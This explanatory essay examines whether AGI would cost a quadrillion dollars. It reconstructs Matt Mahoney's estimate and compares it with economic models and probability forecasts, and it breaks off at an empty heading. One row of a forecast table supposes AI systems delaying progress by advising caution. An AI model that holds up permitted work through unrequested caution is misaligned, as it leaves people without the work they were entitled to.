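# Would artificial general intelligence cost quadrillions of dollars and the work of billions of people?

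## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Unlike a chess program or a face recogniser, which does one job, an AGI could move from contract law to chemistry to bookkeeping, as an educated person can with some study. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build such a system, and at least as widely about what it would cost. One of the highest estimates is that AGI would take about a quadrillion dollars and the knowledge of billions of people, which would put it beyond any single company or project.

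The best-documented version of the claim comes from Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who has worked on data compression for more than 25 years. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls that in 2013 he put the cost of automating human labour at $1 quadrillion. Most of the money would go on collecting what people know, which he put at 1 Gb (a billion bits) per person, gathered no faster than people can speak or type. On a mailing list for AGI researchers, he defended the figure and explained that it covered several billion human-level intelligences. His estimate is therefore for automating all human work, which is a larger undertaking than building a single AGI, and it is one quadrillion dollars rather than the several that the claim implies.

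Mahoney thinks events have proved him right. He says that by the end of 2025 the world had had AI for three years, and it had not yet noticeably affected the job market. This is weak evidence that AGI would be expensive, because the same thing would happen if the technology were cheap and employers took years to reorganize their work around it.

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. World output, the value of everything all countries produce in a year, is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so a quadrillion dollars is a little over eight years of world output. In 2013, when world output was below $80 trillion, it was about thirteen years. A quadrillion dollars is also about $120,000 for every person alive, and a company spending a billion dollars a day would take more than 2,700 years to spend it.

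### Language models, training and FLOP

Most general-purpose AI systems today are built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or piece of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. To write, the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

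The idea dates back to at least 1948, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English from tables of how often letters and words follow one another. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* opens its history of AI with Shannon's paper. In that history, many of the founding ideas date from the 1950s and 60s, decades before machines could carry them out. If that is right, a shortage of computing power, rather than of algorithms, probably held the field back. This is one reason arguments about the cost of AGI so often turn into arguments about the cost of computation.

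Mahoney came to the subject through compression, which is an application of prediction. If a program gives the next word in a text a probability *p*, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The program that predicts a text best therefore produces the smallest file, so the size of the file measures the quality of the predictions.

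In 1999 Mahoney proposed that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a human. The next year he began a series of compressors that used neural networks, the broad family of programs that includes today's language models. In 2006 he created the Large Text Compression Benchmark, from which, he writes, researchers learned how prediction accuracy depends on speed and memory. It became the basis of the Hutter Prize, a contest for computationally efficient text prediction. The quadrillion-dollar estimate therefore came from someone who expected text prediction to work.

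A language model stores its abilities in its parameters, usually billions of numbers that determine how the program turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Training starts with random values and finds better ones. The computer runs the model on real text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts each one slightly in the better direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on practice tasks, so that it follows instructions and finishes jobs instead of just continuing text.

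*Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* describes the main stage of training by four numbers: the number of parameters (*N*), the number of tokens in the training text (*D*), the computation used (*C*) and the final loss (*L*). The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, which is Mahoney's compressed file size divided by the number of tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recorded these numbers for several hundred models and fitted a statistical law to them. Developers can use the law to estimate in advance how well a model of a given size will predict after training on a given amount of text.

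The unit for *C* is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: the number of operations performed each second.) A standard rule of thumb connects the first three numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. To process the token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

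Chinchilla, the model from the DeepMind work, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a good AI chip from the early 2020s, one chip would need almost nineteen years. A thousand chips would need about a week if they never stood idle, but in practice they are idle more than half the time while data moves between them. Chinchilla is small by present standards, but the same calculation applies to larger models.

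Running a finished model is called inference. It takes less computation per token than training because the parameters don't change, so only the two operations per parameter remain. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A thousand-token reply takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a fraction of a second on the same chip. About four billion such replies would use as much computation as the training did. Newer systems often work through a problem at length before they answer. On hard tasks they may produce hundreds of times more tokens than the user sees, so a task can take far more computation than a short reply.

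An estimate of what AGI would cost depends on whether it covers training, inference or both. A developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, while the cost of inference grows with the amount of work the model does. The price of creating one capable system is therefore mainly the cost of training, but using AGI to replace the world's workforce would mean paying for inference every working day.

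### What people mean by AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" has never had a settled meaning. Pei Wang's overview *Artificial General Intelligence* traces the research field to a book of the same title, which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and published in 2006, and to a workshop that year with around forty researchers. The name came from psychology, where "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, is whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers at the workshop did not agree on a definition or a method, but they shared a conviction that intelligence has many sides and that researchers should study it as a whole.

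Sixteen years later, people were no closer to agreeing on what AGI meant. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak (2022) set out to estimate roughly what it would take to reach AGI by scaling up existing systems. The first problem he met was that people used the term for a range of different things.

Some definitions of AGI concern only ability. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledges that AGI is "a weakly defined term" but uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. His definition sets no condition on price and does not require ability in every field or any physical work.

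Economists tend instead to define AGI by the work it can do. For Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, AGI makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work using computing power. This is a far more demanding standard, although it requires only that machines be able to do the work. Restrepo expects that people may keep doing certain kinds of work that the economy does not need for its growth.

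Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, explicitly include cost in their definition. Their "transformative" AGI performs nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this is a much higher standard than AGI that surpasses people but is expensive to run, or AGI that is cheap but uneven. They reach their forecast by multiplying the probabilities of a series of necessary steps, and it applies only to this higher standard, not to AGI in Altman's sense.

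Whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition is based on ability or cost. Imagine a system that does the work of an accountant, a lawyer and a chemist as well as good professionals do, but uses $1,000 worth of computing an hour. It would arguably be AGI by Altman's definition, but it would not be transformative AGI by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, because hiring the professionals would be cheaper. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, the system would come much closer to meeting the second definition without becoming more intelligent.

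Some people use the term more loosely. In a World Economic Forum interview, Robin Pomeroy asked Benjamin Larsen, who leads the Forum's council on AGI, whether the language models of recent years were already general intelligence to some degree. Larsen replied that one could say so. If those models count as AGI, the quadrillion-dollar claim is already wrong, since no developer has spent anywhere near that much. The claim is much harder to dismiss under a definition such as Restrepo's.

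Mahoney distrusts the idea of a threshold. Intelligence, he writes, "is not a point on a line", and he argued as early as 2010 that computers had long been smarter than people on some tests and not on others. That may be why he estimated the cost of an outcome, the automation of human labour, rather than the cost of a machine. Anyone who cites his figure as the cost of "building AGI" is therefore misdescribing what he estimated.

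From here on, AGI means one AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Full automation means machines doing all the paid work people now do, including physical work, at equal or lower cost. Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar estimate is for full automation.

### The assumptions behind the claim

Anyone who accepts a quadrillion dollars as the price of AGI has taken a position on several questions, and a mistake about one can outweigh the rest. Are the builders trying to make one general system or a replacement for every worker? How much computation does human-level ability need, what does that computation cost, and how quickly is the cost falling? Where does the knowledge come from, and must somebody collect it from people one at a time? Is intelligence one problem that a single method could largely solve, or many separate ones? How much of the work has the field already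 done, and will a few thousand engineers, a large part of humanity, or AI systems themselves do the rest?

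## How the quadrillion-dollar figure is calculated

Most of Mahoney's estimate is the cost of the time people would spend telling machines what they know. It depends on how much a person knows, how fast they can communicate it, what an hour of their time is worth and how many people there are.

Jack Clark (2017) listed the main technical inputs from Mahoney's essay in *Issue 28* of his newsletter, *Import AI*. To replace all human labour, the machines would have to perform 10²⁶ operations a second, store 10²⁵ bits, and take in and send out 10¹⁹ bits a second. They would learn from people at 7 bits per person per second. There were about 7.2 billion people in 2013, so the machines would have well over a billion bits a second of input and output for each person they replaced. That is some 200 million times faster than each person could give them information, which is why Mahoney expected collecting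 that information to cost more than the hardware.

Clark called the essay a "virtuoso performance of extrapolation". He also compared it to Numberwang, a comedy sketch in which quiz show contestants call out numbers and the host declares some of them winners for no apparent reason.

### The sum

Clark's list does not include an hourly rate of pay. The calculation below is therefore a reconstruction, using round numbers that lead to Mahoney's total:

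*cost = people × (bits per person ÷ bits per second ÷ 3,600) × pay per hour*

Suppose a person knows 10⁹ bits, which is Mahoney's figure, and can communicate 10 bits a second. Communicating all of it would take 10⁸ seconds, or about 27,800 hours. That is almost fourteen years of work at 2,000 hours a year. At $5 an hour, it would cost about $139,000 per person, or $1 quadrillion for 7.2 billion people.

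Five dollars an hour is close to the average value of an hour's work in 2013. World output that year was nearly $11,000 per person, and dividing this by 2,000 working hours gives a little over $5. This calculation counts children and pensioners as workers. In effect, the reconstruction amounts to everyone in the world stopping work for fourteen years to dictate what they know, which would cost fourteen years of world output.

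The estimated cost therefore grows as the world gets richer. With today's population and output, the same calculation gives about $1.7 quadrillion. Computers have become much cheaper since 2013, but people's time has become more expensive.

The reconstruction probably differs from Mahoney's own calculation in its details. At 7 bits a second, the rate in Clark's list, each person would need 39,700 hours, and the total at $5 an hour would be $1.4 quadrillion. An hourly rate of $3.50 would bring the total down to $1 quadrillion. Mahoney attributes most of the quadrillion to collecting knowledge, but not all of it, so the rate would have to be lower still to include the cost of hardware. He may have put a lower value on people's time, or allowed for overlap in what they know.

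### Why about ten bits a second

People can communicate knowledge at a rate equal to their speaking speed multiplied by the information in each character of English. People talk at about 150 words a minute. An English word averages about five and a half characters, including the space after it, so speech runs at about 14 characters a second.

If English text were a random sequence of the 26 letters and the space, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Real English carries much less because readers can guess a lot of it. After "the United Sta", for example, the next few letters add almost no information.

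Shannon measured the information in English text by asking people to guess it one letter at a time and counting their guesses. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that his results put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead. A gambler's winnings grow faster when the text is more predictable, so they also measure its information. Cover and King got an upper bound of 1.25 bits. Cryptographers had put the figure at 1.5 using counts of short letter sequences.

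In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to narrow Shannon's range by having computer models play the guessing game. He already knew the models' true information content, so he could see where it fell between the bounds that the game produced. He reports that English probably contains 1.1 bits per character or less. He suspects that the betting experiment gave too high a figure because people overrate long shots, as they do when they buy lottery tickets.

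Speech carries about 14 bits a second at one bit per character, or between 8 and 18 using Shannon's bounds. Typing at 40 words a minute produces fewer than 4 bits a second. Ten bits a second is therefore a reasonable estimate for a mixture of talking and typing, and so is the 7 in Clark's list. Neither is likely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

These rates depend on what the listener already knows. Shannon's guessers knew English and a good deal about the world, and the one bit per character measures what they still could not predict. A listener who also knew the speaker's trade would predict more and so learn less from each sentence.

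### Why a gigabit per person

The figure of 10⁹ bits per person is less certain. It appears in Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, where he explains why he chose a gigabyte of text for his compression contest. A gigabyte is a billion characters, which would compress to a billion bits at one bit per character.

He gives three reasons for thinking this is about the right size for a human mind. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from rates of learning and forgetting that people hold about 10⁹ bits in long-term memory. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that a machine with 10⁹ bits of memory would pass his test within fifty years. Someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking and listening processes roughly a gigabyte of language in a lifetime.

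Only Landauer's figure is an estimate of what people remember. Mahoney notes that Turing did not explain where his number came from. The lifetime total measures the language a person processes, most of which they forget. It is also rough, since three hours of speech a day for seventy years comes to nearly four gigabytes. The total could easily be several times too high or too low.

At one bit per character, a gigabit is about 180 million words of text, or some two thousand novels. If a lifetime of language is the right way to think about that gigabit, most of the words came from other people, so much of what they conveyed must also be in other people's heads or in books.

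People also have knowledge they cannot put into words, such as how to swim or recognize a particular face, to use Mahoney's examples. He thinks a machine could pass the Turing test without it, since the test is conducted in writing and a blind person can say what colour the sky is. But his quadrillion-dollar figure is for automating all human labour, including the work of roofers and nurses. Machines would have to acquire those physical skills by some means other than speech, and a calculation based on speech leaves out the cost.

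### What happens when the inputs change

The calculation is a product, so doubling the pay or the number of bits doubles the cost. The table changes one input at a time. "Overlap" is the share of a person's knowledge that other people also have, which the machines need to collect only once.

| Input changed | Hours per person | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10⁹ bits, 10 bits/s, $5 an hour, 7.2 billion people, no overlap) | 27,800 | $139,000 | $1 quadrillion |
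| 4 bits a second (typing) | 69,400 | $347,000 | $2.5 quadrillion |
| 18 bits a second (speech, Shannon's upper bound) | 15,400 | $77,000 | $560 trillion |
| 10⁸ bits per person | 2,780 | $13,900 | $100 trillion |
| 10¹⁰ bits per person | 278,000 | $1.4 million | $10 quadrillion |
| $20 an hour | 27,800 | $556,000 | $4 quadrillion |
| Only the world's workers, about 3.3 billion | 27,800 | $139,000 | $460 trillion |
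| 90% overlap | 2,780 | $13,900 | $100 trillion |
| 99% overlap | 278 | $1,390 | $10 trillion |
| 99.9% overlap | 28 | $139 | $1 trillion |

Overlap matters most because its estimate could plausibly be off by the largest factor. The speed of speech and the number of people are known to within a factor of two or three, and the size of human memory perhaps to within a factor of ten. Overlap could reduce the cost a hundredfold or a thousandfold. At 99% overlap, collecting the world's knowledge would cost about one month of today's world output.

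For the purpose of automating work, the true overlap may well be above 99%. An overlap of 99% would still leave each person with ten million bits that nobody else has, which is about 1.8 million words, or twenty novels. A bookkeeper shares her language, arithmetic, accounting rules and common sense with millions of others. She alone knows things like which customers pay late, why one account never balances, and what happened to her on holiday in 1994. It is hard to believe that her job depends on twenty novels' worth of such knowledge.

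Two complications push the other way. The $10 trillion figure assumes that collecting the shared knowledge costs almost nothing, which is true only if each piece of it is widely shared. If each piece is known to *k* people, and a fraction *u* of what each person knows is theirs alone, the bill is

*$1 quadrillion × (u + (1 − u) ÷ k)*

The total is $11 trillion if *u* is 1% and a thousand people share each piece. It rises to $109 trillion if only ten people share each piece, as might happen with the working habits of a small office.

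The 278 hours per person in the table would be enough only if nobody spent time repeating information the machines already had. If people talked about whatever came to mind, most of it would be repetition, and collecting the last 1% of the information could take nearly as long as collecting all of it. A system that asked good questions would avoid most of this waste, but it would already need to understand a good deal about the person's work.

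The reconstruction also prices one person's knowledge at $139,000. The total reaches a quadrillion dollars because that price is multiplied by 7.2 billion people. This multiplication is justified only if the builders need what every individual knows and cannot get most of it from fewer people or from existing text.

### A market of specialists

In July 2011, on a discussion group for AGI developers, Mahoney described a system more like the internet than a company interviewing everyone on Earth. It would consist of a great many specialists, some human and some machine, with an index to route each message to those who could deal with it.

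To the user, it would look like an email program without a "to" box. Suppose someone types that their boiler keeps losing pressure. Their computer signs and timestamps the message and passes it to other computers on the network, which Mahoney calls peers. If every peer forwarded each message to two others at random, the message would reach all of them in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. But sending every message to every peer would swamp a large network, so peers would store past messages and compare new ones with them to identify what their neighbours specialize in. The boiler question would then go to peers that had handled questions about heating, and from there to a plumber or a program that could answer it.

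Mahoney expected competition to keep the system useful. Anyone could set up a peer, and peers that supplied good information would gain a good reputation, which would let them charge for ranking some messages above others, much as websites sell advertising. He wanted to keep a few large companies, and the governments that regulate them, from controlling which parts of the internet people see.

Under this design, the quadrillion dollars is the value of the time that billions of people would spend contributing knowledge as they asked and answered questions for their own reasons. Nobody would actually pay that sum. Mahoney thought that designing the software would take very little effort by comparison. He likened it to the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the basic standards of the Web, which he said took one person six weeks, whereas building the Web itself was an enormous undertaking. On this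 view, a small team could start building AGI but would need many other people to finish it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a company would have to spend if it tried to build a general system in some other way.

The design also leaves open the hardest technical problem, which is how peers would judge what is relevant and whom to trust. One member of the group objected that similarity is a poor guide to what people want, because someone who posts an idea would like a few replies from experts, not hundreds of posts that resemble their own. Mahoney agreed that peers would have to be intelligent enough to make these judgments, and called this a hard problem that the market would settle. He listed several existing AI projects, along with text compression, as possible ways of matching messages to answers. But building a program that can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one on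 any subject would be a large part of building AGI, and Mahoney's 2011 description does not include an estimate of its cost.

Mahoney never built the first peer. He recalls that, because of the cost, he chose to work on language modelling and ways to measure it.

### The evidence Mahoney offers

Mahoney defended the quadrillion-dollar figure to other AGI researchers as one of three conclusions from twenty years of work. The other two were that neural networks make the best language models and that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computing time and memory. Those two rest on his compression benchmark, which by then had tested thousands of versions of about 200 programs.

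The benchmark, which Mahoney still maintains, uses the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Mahoney explains in *Large Text Compression Benchmark* that programs compete to produce the smallest file, and that the size of the program needed to unpack it counts towards the total. Without that rule, a contestant could put the whole text inside the unpacking program and submit an empty file.

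His reason for treating this as a test of intelligence is a short piece of probability. Suppose a machine knows how likely people are to produce any given string of text. For a question *q* and a possible answer *a*, it can work out

*P(a | q) = P(qa) ÷ P(q)*

which is the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone. If the machine picks its answers according to these probabilities, it will answer as people do, and a judge will have no way to tell it apart from them. Mahoney adds that it need not copy any particular person, because judges expect people to differ.

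That is a good argument for working on text prediction, but it does little to support the quadrillion-dollar figure. If a machine can pass for human without copying anyone in particular, it does not need a separate gigabit from each of 7.2 billion people. The benchmark uses text that volunteers had already written and that Mahoney could collect for free. He also expected programs to learn from such text, because people had tried for fifty years to enter knowledge by hand and had always failed. Cyc, the best-known attempt, had been under way for 22 years by then.

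For the cost estimate, Mahoney cited his 1998 master's thesis, which used computer simulations to show that an index spread across many machines can grow very large and survive failures, as his network of specialists would require. He also cited his argument that an AI sealed off from the outside world cannot improve itself, which would rule out one possible shortcut.

Neither the thesis nor the argument about sealed-off AI measures any of the quantities in the calculation. The thesis is evidence that the network could work, but not that it would be the cheapest way to automate labour, and it doesn't show how much people know or how much of that they have in common. Even if the argument about sealed-off AI is right, it does not apply to a system that can read the internet and run experiments.

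Mahoney acknowledged to the other researchers that his results did not rule out cheaper routes to AGI, although he doubted that logic-based systems would provide one.

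## One general system or the automation of all human work

A cost estimate for AGI can refer to any of four things: developing the first general system, running it to do one person's job, running enough copies to replace the workforce, and building robots for work that needs a body. Mahoney's estimate of a quadrillion dollars covers all four, because it is for several billion human-level intelligences doing every kind of job. A company that wanted one general system would pay only to develop it and to run it as much as it had use for.

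| What the money buys | When the bill comes | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the first general system | Once, before the system does any work | Research, failed experiments, training |
| Running one worker's equivalent | Every hour the system works | Computation per task, the price of chips and power |
| Running enough copies to replace the workforce | Every hour, for every copy | The number of workers |
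| Replacing physical work | For each robot, and again when it wears out | The number of robots, the price of parts and repairs |

### Why the first copy costs more than the second

Suppose a company spends $50 million writing a program that fills in tax returns. The development cost is $50 million per firm if only one firm ever uses the program, but $50 per firm if a million do. Each additional copy costs no more than a download.

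AI models have the same cost structure. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by the research group Epoch AI on an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one, because developers can copy the trained parameters. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Unlike the tax program, though, a large model needs expensive chips for every hour it works, so a second copy saves the cost of training but not of inference.

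People are much harder to duplicate, because a second accountant needs as many years of education as the first. Mahoney treats machine workers similarly by counting the cost of each person's knowledge separately.

Developing a general system could cost far less than using it to automate all human work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system costs $100 billion to develop and $5 an hour to run. One copy doing one job for 2,000 hours a year would cost $10,000 a year to run. If 3.3 billion copies replaced all the world's workers, the development cost would be about $30 per copy, but running them would cost $33 trillion a year, or about a quadrillion dollars over thirty years.

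Full automation could therefore cost as much as Mahoney thinks even if developing AGI cost a ten-thousandth of that. But employers would pay the quadrillion dollars year by year in place of wages, and only if the machines were cheaper, so nobody would have to raise it in advance.

Developers can also shift some of the cost from training to inference, by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each task. The GATE paper describes the exchange with a formula:

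*effective training = actual training × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)*

Here *m* is between about 1 and 2. If it is 2, using 100 times as much inference on a task has the same effect as ten times as much training. A developer could reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the training, but the hardest tasks would cost 100 times as much to run. That might suit a drug company with a handful of very valuable questions, but it would be far too expensive for anyone trying to replace 3.3 billion workers. Epoch AI expects the exchange to work over only a few powers of ten, and some tasks will be too complex for a small model however long it runs.

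The first AGI could therefore be a system that few people can afford to employ.

### Enough copies for a workforce

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the world's new chips could run. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software as a person would. They started with projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They then calculated how many chips that memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

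If the agents used the most capable current models and ran day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run enough agents to match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees, more than twice the world's workforce. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, a tiny fraction of a quadrillion.

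These figures count hours of work but don't measure its quality. Current models cannot do most jobs from start to finish, so 8 billion workers' worth of agent hours would not replace 8 billion workers. But if a model could do those jobs and was no more expensive to run than current ones, the hardware for that many workers would cost far less than Mahoney's total.

Robots are different because each one needs its own motors, sensors and batteries. A billion robots at $20,000 each would cost $20 trillion, or about two months of world output. The total would reach a quadrillion dollars only if each robot cost $1 million. Both prices are illustrations, since nobody sells a robot that can do all the work of a roofer or a nurse.

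Economic models tend to leave this cost out. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), the post introducing its model of the same name, that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although many tasks would need extra equipment such as robots. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery the work requires, and counts the energy they use as part of the computing resources.

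### What full automation would be worth

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman considers what would happen if computers became as energy-efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. An AI doing work worth $100 an hour, every hour of the year, would produce $876,000 of value and use about $18 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Current hardware is far less efficient than that, and the chips would cost much more than the power. Even so, the value of work can be a very poor guide to the cost of doing it.

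This matters because a quadrillion dollars can also be reached by estimating the value of automating all human work. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year. If workers receive roughly half of world output, the total is now nearer $55–60 trillion. Machines that did all this work would save that amount every year, so a buyer would want to know what all the future savings are worth today.

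At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in a year is worth 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95 cents, now. A dollar due in two years is worth about 91 cents, and so on. Adding up the whole series gives a simple formula:

*value today = yearly saving ÷ interest rate*

Dividing $55–60 trillion by 0.05 gives $1.1–1.2 quadrillion. This is the most that all buyers together should be willing to pay for machines that could start tomorrow and do everyone's work at no running cost. The figure doesn't depend on what the machines cost to develop, just as a tax program that saves a million firms $1,000 a year is worth $1 billion a year to them whatever it cost to write.

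The value also depends heavily on the assumptions. It is $1.8–2 quadrillion at 3% interest and $550–600 trillion at 10%. If the machines arrived in twenty years, they would be worth about $415–450 trillion today at 5% interest. If they cost $33 trillion a year to run, as in the earlier example, they would save only the remaining $22–27 trillion a year, which would be worth $440–540 trillion.

The builders of the machines could not expect to collect all of this either. In Restrepo's model, once AGI is widespread, people earn no more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work takes 15 units of computing to reproduce, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. Nobody would then pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. If better algorithms cut this to 3 units, the limit would fall to $6 an hour, and the machines' owners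 could charge no more than that for the same work.

### How much an economy should invest

Economists have tried to estimate how much investment in AI would be sensible, given what automation might be worth. GATE is a simulation of the world economy in which a single planner makes this decision. The planner can buy chips or pay for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. More computation allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more computation.

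In the simulation, the share of tasks that AI can do grows with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The user sets the level of computation at which the share starts to rise and the level at which it reaches 100%. If the second level is 100,000 times the first, each tenfold increase between them lets AI do another fifth of the tasks it couldn't do at the start. The planner chooses the investments that give people the most consumption over time, with future consumption given less weight than present consumption.

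Potlogea and Ho report that the best level of investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The figure is this high because $50 trillion a year of pay is at stake, so achieving full automation even one year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Actual spending is far below GATE's optimum. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* puts capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at about $380 billion in 2025, a sixty-fifth of that optimum, and reports an estimate of $755 billion for 2026. When Epoch AI released the model, it said that spending a fifth of world output on AI straight away was unrealistic and advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

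To make the simulation more cautious, Potlogea and Ho had the planner greatly underestimate the returns to research, because in reality competitors get much of the benefit. This barely changed the first year's investment. When they also gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, the best investment fell to about 15% of world output, which was still many times what anyone was spending.

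Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. Investors may expect heavy regulation or taxes, or think robots will be expensive, or the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It could equally be evidence that investors doubt one of the model's basic assumptions, that every task can be automated with enough computation.

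The user supplies the amount of computation that full automation needs. The simulation then calculates how much it is worth spending to get there sooner, so either way, $25 trillion is not an estimate of what AGI costs. Even at $25 trillion a year, it would take forty years to spend a quadrillion dollars.

The results for partial automation are more relevant to whether the world could afford a very large bill. With GATE's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with cautious assumptions and with workers unable to move to new tasks after AI took over their old ones. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. If that is even roughly right, the early stages of automation could make the economy large enough to pay for the later ones. But Potlogea and Ho consider the standard forecast of 23% growth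 in 2027 extremely unlikely, so how fast this would happen is very uncertain.

Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing power as given, so it does not give a best level of investment. But it suggests that automating everything might never be worthwhile for an economy. He distinguishes knowing how to build AGI from having enough computation to use it. Some tasks might take so much computation that it would be better to leave them to people and use the computers elsewhere.

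In his model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. He says people might keep work such as crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. Mahoney's estimate is for automating all human labour, so it may include the cost of automating jobs that nobody would pay to automate.

### The case for a high bar

One could object that the important question is when machines can do most of the world's work at a price people will pay, and that a single expensive AGI would be a curiosity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the best case for judging AI by this standard. They wrote their paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They took the contest's standard of human cost or less to mean that machines must be doing most human work by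 2043 for less than $25 an hour, so replacing every human driver with self-driving vehicles would not be enough.

They divided the path to this outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one worker's equivalent costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
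| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

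A low running cost is the least likely step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a hundred times the highest figure Restrepo quotes. The GATE paper gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Matching the lower estimate for the brain would take 100,000 of these chips, or $3 billion of hardware for one worker. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for AGI needing 10,000 times less computation than the brain, or 10,000 times more, but they expect hardware to improve no more than about 100-fold in fifteen years. If they have overestimated the brain's computation, this step becomes much easier.

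Only the first two of the ten steps are about whether anyone can make a general system, and their combined probability is 24%. The other eight reduce this to 0.4%, so most of the pessimism is about making AGI cheap, giving it bodies and deploying it everywhere before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much better odds after that date, and they do not estimate the project's total cost. Someone could accept all their numbers and still think that one company could build an AGI for a few hundred billion dollars.

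The usual objection to this kind of forecast is that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves and say it would be a good one if a forecaster overlooked other routes to the same result or forgot to revise each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

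They argue that they avoided both. Their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and they changed several estimates to fit a world in which AGI was on its way. In such a world they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than now, but also a greater risk of war and regulation.

The second mistake can make a large difference. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in an easy world, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is 17%, because success at the first few steps would be strong evidence that we live in the easy world. If the first step succeeds, the second has a 75% chance, and if both succeed, the third has an 84% chance.

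AGI may well be like this to some extent. If researchers found algorithms that learned faster than people, those systems could help to design robots and chips, so success at the second step should make the next three much more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider this help but doubt it would speed up hardware much, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. Their argument is reasonable for chips but less convincing for robots, where much of the difficulty is in the software. Their estimate is therefore probably too low, although full automation by 2043 would still be a demanding target even with considerably better odds.

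### AI and the job market

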